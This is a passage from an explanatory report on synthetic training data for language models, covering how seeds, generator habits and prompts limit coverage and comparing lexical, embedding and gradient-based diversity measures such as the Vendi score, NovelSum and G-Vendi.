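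The record also shows whether the pipeline used the seeds as intended. Eslamloo and Roy's audit found that four bugs in their reference set had produced no pairs in the final dataset, while two of the unusually large pairs they had left out of that set had produced 82. They hadn't kept the lists from which the pipeline selected seeds, so they couldn't work out why the four bugs went unused. Rejected items have no record of their seeds, so nobody can tell from that file whether the filters rejected the descendants of some bugs more often than others. It is easy to store the seed identifiers, the full prompt and the generator's version with every item, including the rejected ones.

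### The case that seeds are only a starting point

The generator has learned from far more text than any seed set contains. On this view, it learns what a task looks like from the seeds and draws the subjects from its own knowledge. A person shown six recipes and asked for more can likewise write one that resembles none of them.

The classic evidence comes from the 2022 paper Self-Instruct, in which Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 119 language-processing tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. The original model scored 6.8. After training on data generated from 175 seeds, it scored 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with private user data and human labels. The seed writers had not consulted the test tasks.

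Another comparison may be stronger evidence. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on a large existing collection of language-processing tasks, and 51.6 after training on that collection plus the Self-Instruct data. The model must have learned something useful from the generated data that it did not learn from the existing collection.

More recent work also suggests that a few seeds can be enough for some purposes. In *DataEvolver* (2026), a system for preparing training data automatically, researchers cut the number of seeds from 20 to 5. Scores fell moderately on some tasks, but the model still beat ordinary fine-tuning on six of seven benchmarks. The seeds there specify the format and quality of the data, which a handful of examples can do well, rather than the range of situations a model should handle.

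Much of the jump from 6.8 to 39.9 may have come from the model learning to give an answer and stop, because the original GPT-3 tended to keep writing. A model can learn that from a narrow dataset. Consistent with this, performance on the 119 tasks stopped improving after only a few hundred instructions. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that it leveled off because the generated tasks were unlike typical language-processing tasks.

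They also wrote 252 test tasks closer to what users might want, such as help with email, social media and programming. Performance on these tasks nearly leveled off after 16,000 of the 52,000 instructions. Later instructions may mostly have repeated what earlier ones had covered. But poor answers may also have held the model back, since only 54 percent of a sample of the data had a valid instruction, input and output. When a stronger model rewrote the outputs, performance improved by 10 percent with no new instructions. The seeds may have limited the data, but the plateau alone isn't good evidence that they did.

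Some of the paper's authors wrote the 252 tasks and then judged the models' answers. They tried to vary the subjects and formats, and because they had written the tasks, they were well placed to recognize a good answer. But the seeds came from the same authors and their labmates, so the seeds and the test could miss the same subjects, as in the Alpaca comparison.

Wang and colleagues expected most of the gains to go to tasks that are common in the pretraining text, and the method to be brittle on "uncommon and creative instructions". This weakens the argument from pretraining in the cases that matter most for alignment. The generator may be able to describe an unusual situation, such as an agent discovering fraud in the files it was asked to tidy, but it is unlikely to do so unless something in the prompt points to it.

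### Seeds, habits and prompts

A dataset can be narrow because of its seeds, the generator's tendencies, or the prompt. Each cause has a different fix, so a builder who finds a gap needs to know which one caused it.

A subject can be missing from generated data because no seed example led the generator to it. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) isolates the influence of examples better than the math experiment does. The researchers gave models a skewed set of example records about criminal reoffending and asked for more. The main prompt told the models to mirror the patterns in the examples, but the skew carried over even when a shorter prompt asked only for two realistic records. Models can evidently pick up the proportions of their examples without being told to, at least for rows in a table.

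*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) provides a less direct hint. It tested steering, which alters a generator's internal activations while it writes, and found that this generally made the output more varied. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the prompt contained examples, which the paper took as a sign that the examples already constrained the model. The examples may instead have already made the output more varied, leaving steering less to add.

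A generator's habits are the things it tends to write whatever the seeds contain. For example, in RXSynth, when GPT-4o wrote bugs of one common type without examples, its typical method had three statements, while the typical real method had nine. When the prompt included real examples and a target length, GPT-4o's typical method also had nine. The seeds made the data less narrow because the generator's default was narrower than the seeds, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the target length.

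Instructions don't always overcome such habits. One type of bug in RXSynth occurs when a method wrongly rejects a value it has received. Without examples, GPT-4o often swapped the buggy and repaired versions, so the "repair" introduced the error. Eslamloo and Roy revised the prompt to forbid this and switched off a filter that had been discarding some candidates. The share of valid pairs rose from 36 to 59 percent, but 59 of the 62 remaining failures had the forbidden pattern. The pipeline with real examples, which also used a different generator, reached 81 percent.

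The prompt includes the instruction, the number of examples and the number of items requested at once. Requesting more items at once can make them vary considerably more. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one item with requests for 20 in a project on classifying software requirements. Asking for 20 reduced repetitive phrasing by 25 to 28 percent and the similarity between items by 22 to 28 percent. This is probably because the earlier items are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them, while separate requests keep producing the same few ideas.

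### An experiment to tell the causes apart

An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, can separate these causes. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, although they studied web pages rewritten as pretraining text and measured benchmark scores instead of coverage. When they changed only the prompt, the average score ranged from 11.8 to 15.3. When they changed only the size of the generator, it ranged from 13.8 to 15.3, and a generator with 1 billion parameters did better than one with 27 billion.

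With one complicated prompt, however, a generator with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6 and the one with 1 billion scored 13.7. The best generator size therefore depended on the prompt. An experiment with a single prompt would have missed this, so it is safer to test every combination of size and prompt.

For an alignment dataset, a builder could choose ten situations that the seeds include, some common and some rare. One might be a user who wants help hiding a mistake from an employer. The builder then makes a second seed set of the same size, replacing the examples of those ten situations with other examples. Each seed set is used with two generators and two prompts, one asking for more tasks like the examples and one asking for tasks on different subjects, which gives eight combinations. One generator could be a pretrained model without chat training, since chat training often makes a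 model's output more uniform. Each generator should also write one dataset with no seeds, to show what it produces by default.

The filter, the number of items kept and the method of labeling should stay the same for every combination. People, or a model whose labels people have spot-checked, then count how often each of the ten situations appears, without being shown which combination an item came from.

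| Pattern in the counts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The situations appear with the full seeds and disappear with the reduced seeds, for both prompts and both generators | Seeds |
| One generator writes them and the other doesn't, whichever seeds and prompt it gets | Generator's habits |
| They are missing when the prompt asks for similar tasks and return when it asks for different ones | Prompt |
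| They are missing only in particular combinations | An interaction between causes |

Each dataset needs enough items for the counts to be reliable. If a situation appears on average once per 1,000 items, a dataset of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a builder could easily mistake this chance absence for a gap. With 3,000 items, the chance falls to 5 percent. The builder should also repeat each combination with different replacement seeds, because any one choice of replacements may include something close to a removed situation.

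Three repeats of 3,000 items for each of the eight combinations come to 72,000 items. Generating them would cost about $820 at Self-Instruct's 2022 price of a little over a cent per instruction, and labeling them would probably cost more. A builder short of money could start with the two seed sets, one prompt and one generator. If the ten removed situations still appear at about the same rate, the seeds do not limit their coverage. If they disappear, the next step is to try the other prompt, since rewording an instruction is cheaper than writing new seeds.

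## Measuring a dataset by its words and by its meaning

Counting chosen situations in a dataset shows whether it contains them, but someone has to repeat the count for every new version. Many builders would rather compute one number for how varied the whole dataset is. They can compute it from the words, using a lexical measure, or from embeddings, using a semantic measure.

Much of the evidence on these measures comes from Yang, Nan and colleagues' *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They built 53 instruction datasets of 10,000 items each, fine-tuned a model on each, and checked whether datasets with higher diversity scores produced better models. Some datasets were deliberately extreme, such as one example copied 10,000 times, and these show where each measure goes wrong.

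### Measures based on words

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its TTR is 0.8. Long texts score lower than short ones because they repeat words such as "the" more often. To reduce the effect of length, Yang and colleagues computed the ratio on 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) sampled from each item, then averaged it over the dataset.

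That average measures the vocabulary within each item and doesn't compare items with each other. The datasets made of one example copied 10,000 times had an average TTR of 0.887, the highest in the study, while random samples of 10,000 different items averaged 0.870. The copies also scored highest on vocd-D, which estimates vocabulary richness from how quickly the TTR falls as samples get longer.

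MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, handles length differently. A program reads through the text and keeps a running TTR. Each time the ratio falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program counts one segment and starts again. The score is the number of words divided by the number of segments. A score of 70 means that the text runs for about 70 words, on average, before repetition lowers the ratio to the threshold. Text that repeats fewer words scores higher, whatever its topic.

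N-gram entropy measures the variety of phrases across the whole dataset. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and if p is each n-gram's share of the total, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally common phrases give 2 bits. If one phrase makes up 97 percent of the total and the other three 1 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The measure detects templates well, but any unusual string of words raises the score, including nonsense.

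Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. It scores each item against all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means more variety. Large datasets tend to look repetitive on this measure because most ordinary phrases will appear somewhere in a set of 10,000 items.

All four measures share the weakness of the word-overlap filter. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) generated five requests that all call for the same action, looking up the pay of a software engineer in Melbourne. The requests range from 10 to 42 words and from slang to formal prose. This variety helps a model recognize a request however someone phrases it, but it doesn't teach the model a second action. In ToolAce, an existing dataset for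 teaching models to use software tools, 11 of 20 sampled currency values were "USD", and rewording the sentences around them would not have added another currency.

### Vocabulary richness in real and synthetic conversations

People often write to an assistant in plain, repetitive language, so a measure that rewards rich vocabulary, such as MTLD, might rank real prompts below synthetic ones. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the MTLD of its roughly 237,000 generated training examples in the humanities and social sciences with that of 14 other datasets.

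WildChat, which consists of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, scored 70.8, below many synthetic datasets but not all of them. Nine of the other datasets scored higher, including HSS-Synth at 127.5 and Cosmopedia-v2, a synthetic collection made for pretraining, at 158.4. Five scored lower, including Magpie at 70.6 and OpenHermes 2.5 at 53.7. ChatGPT's replies make up about half of WildChat's text, so its score doesn't reflect only what users wrote.

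A second comparison in the same project holds the instructions fixed and varies the answers. Web documents used as answers scored 114.6, a model's own answers scored 123.5, and answers the model wrote while seeing the documents scored 127.9. The model's text had the richer vocabulary even though the team had selected the web documents partly for rich vocabulary. However, a language model had already cleaned up the documents, so they aren't purely human writing.

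None of this suggests that real users ask about fewer things, because MTLD mostly reflects prose style, and models write long answers in a polished style. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that conversations from ShareGPT, which also come from real users, had about the same TTR as Alpaca's synthetic ones (0.850 and 0.853) but produced a much better model. A builder who selects for vocabulary may discard the plain wording that people will use with the finished model.

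### Average distance and nearest-neighbor distance

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of items in a dataset. It is high when items lie far apart overall, but duplicates barely lower it. If a dataset contains ten examples copied 1,000 times each, nine in ten pairs still consist of two different examples. In Yang and colleagues' study, such datasets scored 0.589, while 10,000 different items from WizardLM, a set of model-written instructions, scored 0.578. A hundred examples copied 100 times each scored 0.634, the same as random samples of 10,000 different items.

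Nearest-neighbor distance is the average distance from each item in the dataset to the closest other item. It detects copies but penalizes them too heavily, because a single copy of every item brings the score to zero. Datasets with 5,000 examples copied twice scored 0.001, as did datasets with 50 examples copied 200 times. Odd items also raise the score, including garbled text, which often lies far from everything else.

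*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding measures without training any models. The researchers assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

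Nearest-neighbor distance, which Su and colleagues call Chamfer distance, did well, with an average correlation of 0.82, and they recommend it for detecting a larger number of topics. This is consistent with its failure in the other study, because Su and colleagues did not fill their sets with copies. The measure can be useful to a builder who removes near-copies first.

No measure was perfect on real text, and the results depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected evenness poorly with one model and well with another. With embeddings designed to capture writing style, none of the measures could track differences in subject. Scores from different embedding models therefore aren't comparable.

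### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a formula that ecologists use for the effective number of species in a habitat. Their score is the effective number of distinct items in a dataset. To compute it for n items, write the similarity of every pair into a square table K, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones, and divide every entry by n. Then:

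Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. If multiplying a table by a column of numbers gives the same column scaled by a factor, that factor is an eigenvalue of the table. The eigenvalues of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be read like the shares of different species in a habitat. An eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a dataset has two copies of a cooking question and two copies of a medical question, and the two questions have nothing in common. With n = 4, the table K/n is:

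| | Cooking | Cooking (copy) | Medical | Medical (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking (copy) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Medical (copy) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying this by the column (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is the same column times 0.5, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue. The column (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of 0.5. These already add up to 1, so the other two are 0. The score is exp(−2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5) = exp(0.693) = 2, so the four items count as two.

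If the cooking and medical questions had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the score would fall to 1.75. Uneven clusters also lower the score. With 99 copies of the cooking question and one unrelated medical question, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01, and the score is 1.06. The medical question barely raises the score, which is a problem for alignment data, where a rare situation may matter most.

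*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extended the score to a family of versions that give different weights to rare items. Yang and colleagues used the version of order 0.5, which squares the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. It would give the 99-to-1 dataset a score of 1.20, so the medical question counts for more, but still not much.

The Vendi score detects clusters of similar items that average dissimilarity misses. When Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules, average dissimilarity ranked one model among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last. The model had produced groups of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the groups were far from one another. The score also clearly separates Yang and colleagues' copied datasets. Their published values are in the millions, apparently because they did not divide the table by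 n. Dividing the values by 10,000 gives about 7 for ten examples copied 1,000 times, 50 for a hundred examples copied 100 times, and 1,600 for a random sample of different items.

The score does not show which subjects make up the total. Suppose half of a dataset is cooking questions with a Vendi score of 8, the other half is medical questions with a score of 2, and the two halves have nothing in common. A rule that Friedman and Dieng prove gives the whole dataset a score of 2 × √(8 × 2) = 8. The cooking questions alone would also score 8, so adding the medical questions leaves the score unchanged.

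Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score and that the result depends on the choice of similarity function. They describe the score as reference-free. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means the score can't be used to detect gaps in a dataset. For example, HSS-Synth had the highest Vendi score of three datasets that Peng and colleagues made from the same seed documents with the same generator, yet they acknowledge that it lacks subfields such as anthropology and religious studies.

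### Cluster entropy and facility location

Two other semantic measures usually use a large pool of data as their reference. For cluster entropy, Yang and colleagues divided their pool into 1,000 groups of similar items and computed −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the dataset in each group. The entropy is highest when every group has an equal share. It does not measure differences within a group, so copies lower the score little if the originals are well spread. Datasets of 1,000 examples, each copied ten times, scored 9.06, slightly above the 8.97 for 10,000 different ShareGPT conversations.

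Cluster entropy can also get so close to its maximum that it hardly distinguishes one dataset from another. Greenstein and colleagues formed clusters from the dataset itself and counted any request without close neighbors as its own cluster. With 1,793 requests, the highest possible score is log₂ 1,793, or 10.81. Their own dataset, which they had built for variety, scored 10.77, and a version of ToolAce that a model had only paraphrased scored 10.80. Both scores were near the maximum because nearly every request had become a separate cluster.

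Facility location measures how well the dataset represents the items in the pool. It takes each pool item's similarity to the closest dataset item and adds these similarities up. (Yang and colleagues' formula adds distances, which would make lower scores better, but their reported values behave like similarities.) Unlike the optimal-transport scores in the math experiment, facility location doesn't require the dataset to be spread evenly over the reference.

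Once a dataset includes an item from each common region of the pool, adding more items barely changes the score. Datasets of 10,000 items chosen in three quite different ways all scored 2.99. With embeddings from another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, datasets of 500 examples copied 20 times scored 3.54, the same as datasets of 10,000 different items. Subjects that are common in the pool also contribute more to the sum. A subject that makes up 0.1 percent of the pool contributes roughly 0.1 percent of the total, so omitting it barely lowers a dataset's score.

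### The 53 datasets

Yang and colleagues drew nearly all of their datasets from a pool of about 396,000 conversations, which combined WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat's synthetic dialogues. They applied no quality filter when choosing items, so that differences in quality would not explain the results. Some datasets were random samples. Others came from selection methods that pick items far from those already chosen, take equal numbers from each cluster, or maximize facility location. Another 24 datasets each contained between 1 and 5,000 different examples, repeated to reach a total of 10,000.

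The team fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and tested the models on AlpacaEval and on MT-bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. They put the two results on a common scale and added them. For each measure, they averaged two correlations with this total: Pearson, which measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, and Spearman, which compares only the rankings. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets.

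| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log determinant distance (from the determinant of the similarity table) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise distance, cosine | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise distance, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.51 |
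| Cluster inertia (squared distances to cluster centers) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius (typical spread along each embedding dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The lexical measures could not separate good datasets from poor ones. Their correlations were slightly negative, but the copied datasets had high lexical scores and produced poor models, so this doesn't mean that a rich vocabulary harms a model.

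The semantic measures did much better but had different weaknesses. Facility location and cluster entropy undervalued datasets of widely spaced items. For example, a method that repeatedly picks the item farthest from those already chosen scored 2.73 on facility location, below Alpaca's 2.83, but its models scored 1.31, against 0.07 for Alpaca's. Distance measures instead gave high scores to widely spaced items and undervalued datasets that took many items from the crowded parts of the pool. Equal sampling from clusters had a lower pairwise distance than a filter that rejected similar items (about 0.65 against 0.70) but produced better models.

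### How NovelSum works

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to correct both mistakes. It gives each item a novelty score, which is a weighted sum of its distances to all other items, and adds up these scores over the dataset:

novelty of item i = Σⱼ (1 / rankᵢⱼ) × √densityⱼ × distanceᵢⱼ

The rank is 1 for the item's nearest neighbor, 2 for the next nearest, and so on, so close neighbors count most. Suppose an item has three others at distances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, all in regions of equal density. The plain sum is 1.6, and the weighted sum is 0.1/1 + 0.6/2 + 0.9/3 = 0.7. If the nearest item moves away to 0.5, the plain sum rises by 25 percent and the weighted sum by 57 percent. Near-copies therefore lower the score, but the distances to other items still count, whereas nearest-neighbor distance ignores them.

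The density term enlarges distances in crowded regions. It is the inverse of the summed distances from item j to its ten nearest neighbors in the pool. If those neighbors are four times as close as usual, the density is four times as high, and its square root doubles the distance. The term is included because two coding questions may have very similar embeddings and still teach different things.

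The abstract gives NovelSum's correlation with performance as 0.97, the rounded average of the Pearson (0.98) and Spearman (0.95) correlations in the text. The average falls to 0.55 without the proximity weights and to 0.91 without the density term. Stronger settings also lower it, to 0.76 when the full density replaces its square root. If the team chose these settings by looking at the same datasets, 0.97 somewhat overstates the correlation. The 0.90 on Qwen is a partial check, since it used a different model and embeddings but the same pool.

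The copied datasets also make a high correlation easier to reach, because almost any sensible semantic measure should rank a few examples repeated many times below thousands of different ones. But NovelSum does more than detect copies, since it also ranked the five main methods of selecting from the whole pool in the order of their LLaMA results, except for one swapped pair.

The strongest evidence comes from using NovelSum to build a dataset. Yang and colleagues repeatedly added the item with the highest novelty until they had 10,000. Models trained on this dataset scored 1.55, compared with 1.32 for the best earlier method and 1.20 for random selection. Yet its cluster entropy was 9.23, compared with 9.80 for random selection, and its facility location score was lower too. The dataset with the best benchmark results therefore represented the pool less completely than a random sample did.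 That may be acceptable for a general assistant, but maximizing NovelSum may leave out particular situations that a builder needs in the data.

### What the pool leaves out

Apart from one sample of Alpaca and one of Dolly, all 53 datasets came from the same pool. If the pool had no conversations in which an agent discovers fraud in the files it is tidying, neither did any dataset drawn from it. That gap could not make one of these datasets better than another, so it could not affect how well a measure predicted performance. A measure could therefore reach a correlation of 0.97 even if all of these datasets shared such a gap.

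Three of the measures also use the pool in their calculations. The pool supplies the groups for cluster entropy, the list of items to represent for facility location, and the densities for NovelSum. None of them can lower a dataset's score for omitting something the pool also omits.

Preparing the pool may have widened some gaps. Yang and colleagues removed items shorter than 256 tokens because these were often low quality. This filter would also remove a brief request followed by a two-sentence refusal. MT-bench and AlpacaEval wouldn't reveal the loss because they mainly measure how helpful answers to ordinary requests are. A model trained without examples of deferring to a person could do well on both.

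Su and colleagues object more generally that a measure may correlate with performance because it picks up something other than diversity that helps the model. Their own benchmark avoids this problem by fixing the number and spread of topics in advance. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and computes an entropy from it, was the best measure overall, and they recommend the Vendi score second. They did not test NovelSum. Ordering sets of Wikipedia sentences correctly, as their benchmark requires, is also only weak evidence that a measure will help someone train an assistant.

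### Are all these metrics flawed?

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. It examines six pairs of metrics that compare generated data with real data. In each pair, one metric measures fidelity, or realism, and the other is called a diversity metric but actually measures coverage, like the one in the math experiment.

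The team tested the metrics on simple artificial data where the correct behavior was known. In one test, the real data had ten clusters, and nine of them disappeared from the generated data, either one at a time or by shrinking together. Only two of the six diversity metrics behaved correctly in both cases. In another test, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, and all twelve metrics failed. Alignment data has differences of this kind. For example, two requests to forward a file may match in topic, tone and length and differ only in whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

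In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that existing metrics could fail to show that two distributions were identical and were easily distorted by outliers. They proposed two replacements, density and coverage. Coverage is one of the two metrics that passed both versions of the disappearing-cluster check, but it failed when the generated data also contained clusters that the real data lacked.

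Räisä and colleagues anticipate the objection that artificial data is too simple to be a fair test, and reply that a metric that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They also argue that even if some of the checks are irrelevant or badly designed, a great many would have to be wrong to rescue any metric. They largely accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful, and ask only that users know how theirs fails.

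The third defense works well for the measures in the 53-dataset study, which did help to rank datasets. Räisä and colleagues didn't test the Vendi score, NovelSum or the lexical measures, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to those either. It applies more naturally to facility location, which also depends on closeness to a reference sample. Their practical advice is still relevant to all these measures. They found no metric suitable for judging whether a dataset is good in absolute terms, and in many cases the scores still changed with sample size at around 10,000 items. A builder can use these numbers to compare two versions of a dataset with the same number of items and the same embedding model, but a score of 0.69 or 1,600 means little by itself.

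The computing requirements in the table assume a dataset of 10,000 items and, for measures that need a pool, a pool of about 396,000. Yang and colleagues computed embeddings for that whole pool in under two hours on eight high-end processors.

| Measure | Outside reference needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, MTLD | None | One pass through the text | Rewards polished prose; averaged over items, TTR misses copies |
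| N-gram entropy | None | One pass through the text | Counts paraphrases and nonsense as variety |
| Self-BLEU | None | Compares each item with all others | Misses paraphrases; worsens as the dataset grows |
| Mean pairwise distance | None | Embeddings and about 50 million pairs | Gives a few widely spaced examples, copied many times, a high score |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | None | Embeddings and a neighbor search | Falls to zero if every item has a copy; rewards outliers |
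| Vendi score | None | Embeddings and an eigenvalue calculation | Barely registers a rare subject; rewards noise |
| Cluster entropy | Usually a pool | Embeddings and clustering of the pool | Ignores differences within clusters; can reach its maximum too easily |
| Facility location | A pool | About 4 billion comparisons | Hardly changes once common regions have a representative |
| NovelSum | A pool, for densities | About 10 seconds on one processor, given embeddings | Sensitive to its settings; can favor novelty over even coverage |

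## Measuring a dataset by its effect on a model

Measures based on words or embeddings describe a dataset's text, but two items can be far apart on all of them and still teach a model the same thing. Model-based measures use either gradients, which show how training on an item would change the model, or activations, which show what the model represents as it processes the item.

### How G-Vendi works

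The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each number shows how to change its parameter to make the example's response more likely. Training makes many small changes of this kind.

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) bases its diversity measure on a known approximation. A small training step on example A improves the model's predictions on example B by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In a toy model with two parameters, if A's gradient is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6, so a step on A helps with B about 60 percent as much as it helps with A itself. If B's gradient were (0, 1), the dot product would be 0, and a step on A wouldn't help with B.

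The measure, G-Vendi, takes four steps:

1. A small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, reads each example, and a program computes the gradient for the response given the prompt.
2. The program scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. It shrinks each gradient from roughly half a billion entries to 1,024 by multiplying it by a random table of 1s and −1s, which approximately preserves the dot products.
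4. It computes the Vendi score of the shortened gradients, which is the effective number of different directions among them.

The toy gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 1.65, and two gradients at right angles score 2. With 1,024 entries per gradient, the score can't exceed 1,024 however large the dataset is.

### Three hundred training runs

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues had a large model generate 1.5 million examples each for math and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Every prompt contained five examples drawn at random from existing datasets. The team then took 300 subsets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples from these pools, fine-tuned a small model on each, and tested it on benchmarks from other sources, seven for each task. They call these tests out-of-distribution, though all seven math benchmarks consist of math problems.

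Random subsets of one pool would all have been about equally diverse. The team therefore made some subsets more varied by sampling evenly from clusters, and others less varied by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already chosen. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and out-of-distribution performance. The math figures are for subsets of 100,000 examples.

| Measure | Math | Language inference |
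|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Skill-set entropy (variety of reasoning skills, as labeled by a language model) | 0.81 | – |
| Embedding Vendi | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean embedding dissimilarity | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity (how surprising a model finds the text) | −0.63 | 0.60 |

Models trained on a varied subset of 10,000 examples often outperformed models trained on a less varied subset of 100,000. But on test problems from the same sources as the seeds, size mattered more than variety.

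In math, the entropy of two-word phrases did almost as well as embeddings. Phrase entropy captures repetition between items, unlike the type-token ratio and vocd-D, the lexical measures that failed in Yang and colleagues' 53-dataset study. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The design of the 300 subsets also helped. Every example for a task came from the same generator and nearly the same prompt, so there was little variation in prose style to distort a word-based measure. The less varied subsets contained examples with similar embeddings or gradients, which tend to share phrases as well, so all the measures would rise and fall together. Phrase entropy may therefore be a way to compare samples from a single pipeline with little compute, but this study doesn't support using it to compare datasets with different origins. Jung and colleagues give the same warning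 about G-Vendi, because the strong correlation appeared only when they controlled data quality carefully.

### Ten thousand seeds or ten thousand personas

A common way to vary generated data is to add a persona to each prompt, such as a beekeeper or a tax lawyer. Jung and colleagues used personas to make two math datasets of 100,000 problems each. The generator worked from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas for the first dataset, and from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas for the second. The team then trained models on samples from both.

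| | 10,000 seeds, 100 personas | 100 seeds, 10,000 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution score, 10,000 items | 54.77 | 38.15 |
| Out-of-distribution score, 50,000 items | 63.48 | 42.14 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 items | 63.22 | 51.94 |
| Embedding Vendi, 10,000 items | 22.03 | 24.49 |
| Embedding Vendi, 50,000 items | 30.79 | 31.16 |

At 10,000 items, the embedding score ranked the worse dataset higher. At 50,000, the two embedding scores differed by less than the variation between runs, while the models' scores differed by 21 points. More data didn't make up for the missing seeds, since 50,000 items from 100 seeds did worse than 10,000 items from 10,000 seeds.

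A builder of alignment data could easily make this mistake. Suppose one seed has a user who wants help hiding an error from an employer. Given different personas, the generator can turn that seed into examples about a nurse who gave a wrong dose, an accountant who reported a wrong total and a pilot who missed a check. The embeddings will spread out because the settings differ, but the model has to learn much the same judgment from each example.

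The experiment is limited because its prompt asked for a problem "similar to the examples above", which ties the output to the seeds, as in the earlier math experiment with seven to 747 seeds. The team also changed the numbers of seeds and personas together. A third dataset with 10,000 of each would have shown whether personas add anything once the seeds are varied. Still, the result shows that 100 times as many personas can't replace 100 times as many seeds under this prompt.

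### What a gradient responds to

Jung and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbors of some problems to see what G-Vendi treats as similar. In one problem, Jenny has six Pokemon cards, Orlando has two more than Jenny, Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the task is to find the total. The closest problem by embeddings is another one about Pokemon cards, while the closest by gradients is about four people with lemons and is also solved by working from one person's count to the next and finding the total. The team concludes that gradients capture how a problem is solved.

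Gradients may also capture the wording of the answer. The solutions to the card and lemon problems both begin "To solve the problem step by step, we start with". In the other two comparisons that Jung and colleagues print, the gradient neighbor's solution also opens much like the original's, while the embedding neighbor's opens differently. This isn't surprising, since the gradient comes from the response. But refusals often share a stock opening, so a refusal to help with a robbery and a refusal to disclose a patient's records could have similar gradients even though the reasons for refusing are different.

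The dependence on responses could be useful for contrast pairs. A word-overlap filter treats "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" as near-copies, but they have different answers and so probably different gradients. However, when one prompt in a pair calls for help and the other for a refusal, the two gradients may partly point in opposite directions. For two items, the Vendi formula gives the same result for a similarity of −0.6 as for 0.6, and it counts two exactly opposite gradients as one item. *Spokes* (2026), which applies G-Vendi to pretraining data, describes the score as encouraging vectors at right angles to each other. Exact opposition is unlikely in a model with half a billion parameters, but the score may undercount the pairs that best teach a model when to refuse.

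The correlation with performance also depends on the choice of proxy. On math subsets of 10,000 items, it was 0.90 with the usual proxy, 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 0.77 with the version of the Qwen proxy without instruction training. The last figure is about what embedding Vendi achieved on the larger subsets. Jung and colleagues tested only math and language inference, so it isn't known how well such small proxies would work on long agent transcripts or difficult requests for advice.

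### Generating for sparse clusters

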